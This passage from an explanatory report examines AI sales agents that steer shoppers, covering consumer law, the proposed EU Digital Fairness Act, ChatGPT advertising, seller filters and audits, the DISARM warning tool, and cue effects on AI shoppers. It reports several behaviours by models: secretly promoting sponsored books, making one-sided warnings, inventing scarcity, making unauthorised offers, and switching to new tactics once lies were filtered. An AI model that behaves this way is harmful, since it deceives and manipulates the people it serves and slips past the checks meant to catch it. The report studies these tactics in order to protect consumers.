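| Version | EU consumer directive | EU AI Act, Article 5 | US section 5 | UK 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
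| Honest advice | Lawful | Outside the ban | Lawful | Lawful |
| One-sided warnings | Unlawful only if the overall impression deceives | Probably outside | Unlawful only if a half-truth misleads | Much as in the EU |
| Invented scarcity | Unlawful | Probably outside, as the harm is small | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Labelled flattery | Probably lawful | Outside the ban | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
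| Timing | Possibly aggressive | Probably outside | Probably lawful | Possibly unlawful |

Invented scarcity is the simplest case. "Only two left" is a false statement about availability, and it is likely to hurry the shopper.

Flattery is usually lawful because sellers may exaggerate in ways nobody takes literally, which American lawyers call puffery. The "Sponsored" label also meets the usual duty to identify advertising, though labels did little to reduce persuasion in the book experiment.

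The timing case is harder. Under the EU directive, courts can consider whether a seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A recent separation might qualify, but the court would also have to find undue influence, which requires the seller to hold some position of power over the customer. The case is somewhat stronger in Britain, where the law can treat shoppers as vulnerable because of their circumstances. In the United States, the FTC would struggle to show that a genuine discount on a sofa bed caused a substantial injury that the shopper couldn't avoid.

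One-sided warnings are the most likely to escape rules against deception. For example, the agent accurately says that the 580-dollar model has a thin mattress but mentions no drawbacks of the 850-dollar one. To show that this is misleading, a regulator would have to identify a false belief it creates. The presentation is probably deceptive if the average shopper would conclude that the cheaper model is unsuitable for a few nights a year, but it may not be if the shopper only comes to like the other mattress more.

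The omission rules don't help much either, because the shopper can read about both models on the shop's site and the law doesn't generally require a seller to point out that a cheaper product would do. But if the agent promises to find "the best option for your needs" while under instructions to favour high-margin models, that promise is misleading. It would also be misleading for the agent to say, when asked, that the 580-dollar model wouldn't be suitable.

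Even where one-sided warnings are unlawful, the violation is hard to prove. European courts and authorities can require a seller to show that its factual claims are accurate, but the claims in these warnings are accurate. A single transcript may look like a salesperson's sincere opinion, so a regulator would need the agent's instructions, or enough conversations to show that its warnings depend on the shop's profit and not on the shopper's needs.

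In the EU and Britain, people who buy goods online can generally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove manipulation. The United States has no general federal right of this kind for online purchases. The 14-day right is of little use to buyers who take longer than that to discover that a cheaper model would have been enough. Those who cancel in time may have to pay for the return, even of a bulky item such as a sofa bed.

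### What the proposed Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the consumer directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and adds new ones for digital selling. It isn't law yet because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it, and it could change considerably.

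Article 10 would ban all traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A similar ban already exists, but only for online platforms and with important exceptions. The new ban could cover one-sided warnings if courts treat an agent's choice of words as part of operating an interface. That reading is plausible, but buttons and menus are the more obvious targets.

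The proposal is clearer about invented scarcity. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban false claims that products are almost sold out. The Czech journalist Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the ban would also cover presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. An agent that asks, "Are you sure you want your guests to sleep badly?" might break that rule.

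The new test of vulnerability would include serious misfortunes that impair a consumer's judgement, which would strengthen the timing case. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also note that continuing to use a service would count as a decision that the law protects. A chatbot that manipulates customers into staying after they say goodbye could then break the law even if they buy nothing.

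The proposal also has rules for AI agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. According to Dolejš, consumers would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. The law professor Christoph Busch, whom Dolejš cites, says a duty to provide information is meant to stop such agents from becoming "double agents". These rules would matter most for assistants that can place orders. An agent that only recommends a sofa bed would still fall mainly under the general rules.

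The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Under the proposal, the new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Science Media Center, which published comments from Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, cites a timetable under which the rules should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

### Enforce the existing law, or add new duties?

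Industry groups argue that European consumer law is already broad enough. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) reports that the CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the proposed act duplicates existing rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also warns of more regulation in areas that EU law already covers extensively.

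General rules do have an advantage over lists of banned tactics, because they apply to tricks nobody had thought of when the rules were written. Enforcing them can also have serious consequences. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The FTC sued under section 5 and a 2010 law on online subscriptions, neither of which was written for AI.

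Consumer and digital-rights groups think that enforcement alone won't be enough. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for updating the law's core concepts and estimates that unfair digital practices cause at least 7.9 billion euros of financial harm a year. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the Commission's proposal but argues that it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm a year, including lost time. Both figures cover many kinds of unfair digital practices, so they don't show how much harm AI sales agents cause.

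One possible addition is a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company from using a customer's trust or information against that customer's interests. The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that hold personal data. Financial law already has similar duties: insurance sellers in the EU must act in the customer's best interests and check that a policy matches the customer's stated needs, and American brokers must recommend investments in the best interest of ordinary customers. A similar duty would make one-sided warnings much easier to challenge, because a regulator could ask whether the 850-dollar model suited the shopper and wouldn't need to find a false belief.

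The main objection is that a furniture shop isn't a financial adviser. Most people know that a shop wants to sell its own goods, and it would be odd to require its agent to recommend a better sofa bed from across the street. Which sofa bed is best also depends on taste. Under such a duty, cautious shops might have their agents list every model and recommend none, and shoppers would lose useful advice.

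Narrower limits on tactics would avoid some of these problems. A law could require an agent to judge every product's drawbacks by the same standards, or to mention a cheaper model that meets the shopper's stated needs. Regulators could test compliance without deciding which sofa bed is best. But an agent trained to maximise sales may find a tactic the rules don't cover, as the booking assistant did when researchers filtered out its lies.

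The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for a general chatbot than for a shop's own agent. People consult a chatbot about their health, work and money, and may expect the same impartial help when they ask about furniture. If the chatbot's provider earns a commission on the 850-dollar model, even a shopper who sees a clear label can't tell whether the chatbot would have recommended it without the payment.

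## Which safeguards exist, and how well do they work?

A chatbot company can decide where promotion may appear, a seller can check what its agent tells customers, and buyers can use software that monitors the agent or shops for them. Most of these safeguards are better at stopping false statements than selective ones, and researchers have tested few of them on real purchases.

### Keeping ads out of the answer

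When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, such as health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not the chats. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

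OpenAI's system also assesses whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If the check works, a shopper who mentions a recent separation won't see an ad for a sofa bed at that moment. Outsiders could test this by writing realistic conversations like that one and counting the ads that appear.

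The promise about answers doesn't cover what happens after a user clicks on an ad. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, AI sales agents that chat with people who click on an ad in ChatGPT. The Korean news article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that these chats carry an advertising label and are separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. The sofa-bed shopper could get a balanced answer from ChatGPT, click on an ad and then hear only about the 850-dollar model.

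Other companies have different policies on advertising in their assistants. Amazon lets brands pay for listings and prompts inside its assistant's chat. Microsoft has shown labelled ads in its chatbot since 2023, and Google has shown them with its AI search answers since 2024. Anthropic deliberately stays out of consumer advertising, according to AESOP Academy (2026). That removes one reason for its assistant to favour a brand, though someone other than advertisers then has to pay for free users. A shop can still build a sales agent on Anthropic's models, and Claude Opus 4.5 promoted sponsored books when Salvi and colleagues instructed it to.

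### Could an outsider check that answers are independent?

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI selects ads in a system separate from the one that writes replies, although a language model reads the chat to suggest ads. Outsiders can verify part of this from browser traffic, and AI Beat (2026) describes an analysis in which ads arrived as separate items in the same stream as the answer. But this shows only how the ads are delivered, and the answer next to them could still favour an advertiser.

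In a better test, an advertiser would switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks, while testers put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT and counted how often it recommended the advertiser's brand. If the brand normally appeared in 20% of answers, the testers would need about 6,500 answers with the campaign on and as many with it off to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 22%. More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so testers could probably find one willing to take part. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be easier, but any difference might come from the plans' different models.

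Even this test would miss a bias that didn't depend on a particular campaign. ChatGPT could treat all brands equally and still turn more conversations towards shopping, creating more opportunities for ads. OpenAI has a growing incentive to let that happen. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at a rate of 1 billion dollars a year, with most campaigns paying per click or bidding for results such as sales. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but the blogger Reece (2026) doubts that a company earning money from ads can resist seeking more of them. Researchers could watch for this bias by regularly asking ChatGPT a fixed set of questions that don't call for a product and counting how often its answers mention one.

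OpenAI's evidence is less useful here. In March 2026 it reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but trust could stay high even if answers were biased, since most readers in the book experiment didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them. OpenAI is also developing pilots with the advertising auditors DoubleVerify and IAS, but these concern whether a conversation is a suitable place for a brand's ad and don't address whether the answer is fair to the user.

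### What the Model Spec says about steering

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Companies that build on the models can direct them only within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

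An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed selling more directly. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it required models to avoid steering users with an agenda and barred developers from presenting a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so this limit probably still applies. It should allow a shop's agent to represent the shop openly, but not to promise impartial advice while following instructions to favour high-margin sofa beds.

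A model may not follow a written rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 secretly promoted books in the Princeton experiment, although the researchers had told it that participants consented to deception. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. The most relevant test for shoppers would put a hidden sponsor in the developer's instructions and not mention consent.

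### Filters, audits and stopping rules

Tannenbaum's trial of Javo used several safeguards that another seller could copy.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on replies | Prices, discounts and policies that don't match the shop's data | Vague praise and one-sided warnings | Auditors found no unauthorised offers from Javo and three from the GPT-5.2 agent |
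| Blind audit of transcripts | Repeated false claims and pressure | Rare faults, and tactics missing from the checklist | Both agents stayed within the limits for false claims and false urgency |
| Handover to a person | Customers getting stuck with an agent that can't help | Customers who don't know they need help | No result reported |
| Stopping rule | A fault continuing for months | Harm that causes no complaint or alert | Two sites paused, for five days in total |

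Both AI agents had the same filter, so the trial doesn't show how many false discounts the filter prevented. A shop could find out by counting the replies its filter blocks. Three false discounts still got through, so a shop also needs people to read transcripts.

The auditors read a random sample of 5,000 conversations, including 1,000 with human staff, plus any that customers had complained about or an automated monitor had flagged. One violation on their checklist was telling a customer that a sofa ships in three days when the shipping time in the shop's data is four to six weeks.

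Javo made unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, well below Tannenbaum's limit of 1%, but it talked to 452,000 visitors. If Javo sent four messages per conversation and the errors were spread evenly, about 2,700 visitors would have received an unsupported claim.

The checklist also covered failing to transfer a customer who asked for a person, evading questions about whether the agent was a bot, and pushing again after a clear refusal. Tannenbaum gives no results for these three faults, although the last is one of the most common complaints about salespeople. Transferring customers to a person takes staff time, but it can also raise sales, as it did in the experiment by Fang and colleagues.

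The stopping rule paused an agent on a site if more than 0.1% of its conversations in a week contained an unauthorised offer, if complaints more than tripled from their earlier level, or if a single incident risked serious harm. An average site had about 200 conversations a week with Javo, so even one unauthorised offer would exceed the first limit. Both pauses were for unauthorised offers. The rule had no trigger for recommending an unnecessarily expensive product, so an agent could do that for five months without being paused.

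Tannenbaum also barred the agents from asking about or inferring a customer's age, health or financial hardship. This rule makes it harder to target vulnerable people, but it prevents an agent from noticing that a customer can't afford what they are about to buy.

### DISARM, a warning system for the buyer

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface, DISARM, that points out manipulation during a chat. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative and says whether the pressure in the latest reply is emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag marks every reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users who click on the reply see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. They can also open a summary of the tactics used so far, which is styled like a nutrition label.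 An early version showed all these details in a permanent panel, but the twelve people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans sought everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Of these, 238 were randomly assigned to have DISARM. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others. The reduction of 12 points, or 78%, has a margin of error of about 4 points.

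DISARM seems to have worked much better than the labels in the book experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. DISARM showed people which words to distrust and why, while a "Sponsored" label showed only that someone had paid. DISARM's users also received several kinds of warning at once, and their experiment concerned beliefs, while the book experiment concerned a choice of product.

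About 40% of users' messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. DISARM reduced users' intention to act on the advice, but by less than it reduced their trust in the chatbot.

The experiment doesn't show whether DISARM makes people more discerning or just more suspicious, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Researchers would need to add an honest chatbot and measure how often DISARM wrongly flags it and whether users then reject good advice. A shopper who dismisses an accurate warning about a thin mattress could be worse off with DISARM than without it.

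The larger obstacle is that DISARM got the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, made before each reply, rather than detecting them in the text. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). Customers therefore can't yet install a version of DISARM that works reliably on any shop's site, and the sellers most willing to share their agents' plans are probably those with the least to hide. Omissions are even harder to flag, because there are no words to highlight when an agent never mentions the 580-dollar sofa bed.

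### Would a buyer's own AI shopper do better?

A buyer could instead use an AI shopper, an agent that compares products and may place the order on the buyer's behalf. It can read the details of two hundred sofa beds without getting tired or feeling rushed by a deadline. But sellers can also write their product descriptions to influence it.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They gave a model two closely matched products and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price is the sentence's price-equivalent. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product at a price premium of *g*, then

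$$\text{price-equivalent} = \text{the smallest } g \text{ for which } S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table gives results for headphones, as a percentage of the price. Jev is a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text.

| Sentence in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
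| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product's description says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If GPT-4o treated sofa beds like headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers would be worth about $75 on the $580 model. Scarcity, which sellers often use to hurry human shoppers, had almost no effect on price. Claude Sonnet avoided the scarce product, choosing it in only 19% of trials when prices were equal. An AI shopper may therefore protect its user from some sales tactics but make them more vulnerable to others.

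Some of this influence could be reasonable, since 10,000 people buying a pair of headphones is some evidence that the headphones are good. But "nine in ten buyers keep it" and "one in ten buyers return it" state the same fact, so a model that pays 22% more after reading the first is responding only to the wording.

Counting only how often a model chose the product with the added sentence would have hidden these differences. With prices equal, GPT-4o chose that product at least 95% of the time in six of the tests, but the price-equivalents in those tests ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A high price-equivalent can also mean that the model is not very sensitive to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Amazon's Nova Micro still chose it 44% of the time.

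The order of products also affects which one a model chooses, and the platform controls that order. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials. For GPT-4o mini, being listed first was worth 14% of the price. Order alone had little effect on people in the book experiment.

These results come from choices between two products, with no reviews to read and no option to buy neither. They cover only headphones and coffee machines, and models newer than GPT-4o may behave differently. Sellers can also test sentences to find more effective ones. When Buecheler and colleagues tested nine sentences and kept the strongest, its price-equivalent in a new test was 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine. Because many customers may use the same model, a seller that finds an effective sentence can use it on all of them at once.

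An AI shopper could reduce some of these effects by converting descriptions into a table of measurements and prices, then comparing the products several times in different orders. This takes more computing, and the table may leave out useful information, such as why people return a mattress. It also doesn't help if the shopper's provider takes money from sellers, or if a store blocks the shopper, as Amazon did with Meta's agent.

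### Separating advice from promotion

A shop or chatbot company could withhold information about which products are sponsored or most profitable from the model that recommends them, and show labelled promotions elsewhere. This prevents instructions to favour a sponsor from influencing the recommendation, unless the company has already built the preference into the model's training or the order of search results. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is a version of this.

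Removing active persuasion would reduce advertising income, and the book experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Compared with chance, active persuasion added 41 sponsored choices per 100 readers, while showing the sponsored book first with an ordinary description added only 7. A sponsor paying for each extra choice would therefore pay about a sixth as much without the persuasion. Free chatbots might then have to carry more ads or offer fewer messages.

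*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggests a more limited separation. The system could pass the conversation to an agent without the hidden incentive if a user refuses, shows discomfort or asks for a balanced view. The sofa-bed shopper could then get a second opinion, but only after realising they needed one.

### Opening prompts and logs to auditors

Independent auditors with access to system prompts, catalogue rankings and logs could find faults that no single customer can see, such as an agent mentioning drawbacks only for low-margin products. They can't tell from a prompt what a model learned in training, so they would also need to test the agent themselves.

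Auditing sales conversations can put privacy at risk, because customers tell sales agents about their money, health and families. Auditors could use transcripts with names removed, but a detailed story can still identify someone. Publishing the agents' prompts would also expose legitimate business secrets, which is a reason to limit access to auditors.

Audits would cost small shops the most per conversation. If reading a transcript takes five minutes and a reviewer costs 30 dollars an hour, reviewing 2,000 transcripts costs 5,000 dollars. For a shop with 200 conversations a week, one such audit a year adds 48 cents per conversation, eight times what Javo costs to run. It would be cheaper to audit the vendor's agent once for many shops, then check each shop's prompt and a small sample of its transcripts.

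### Paying for purchases that customers keep

Shops could pay the vendor of an AI sales agent only for products that customers keep, so that the vendor earns nothing when a buyer quickly regrets a purchase and returns it. But the vendor could still earn more by making the false claim about stock in the earlier example. Honest selling there led to 9.6 lasting sales and 0.4 returns per 100 shoppers. If 10% of the 12 buyers who heard the lie returned the product, the vendor would earn 10.8 fees, compared with 9.6 from honest selling.

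To remove the advantage, the shop would have to charge the vendor for each return. If the charge is *k* times the fee, honesty pays better when

$$9.6 - 0.4k > 10.8 - 1.2k$$

which means that *k* must be greater than 1.5. A charge that high would also penalise vendors for late deliveries and damaged goods, which they can't control. It could lead them to neglect customers who often return things for good reasons, such as people unsure of their clothing size.

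Waiting to see what customers keep also delays the information a vendor needs to improve its agent. If the same agent handles returns, it has a new reason to talk unhappy buyers out of them. The shop should therefore give that job to an agent or employee whose pay doesn't depend on whether the buyer returns the item. Even then, the vendor would earn its full fee from a shopper who keeps the 850-dollar sofa bed without learning that the 580-dollar one would have met their needs.
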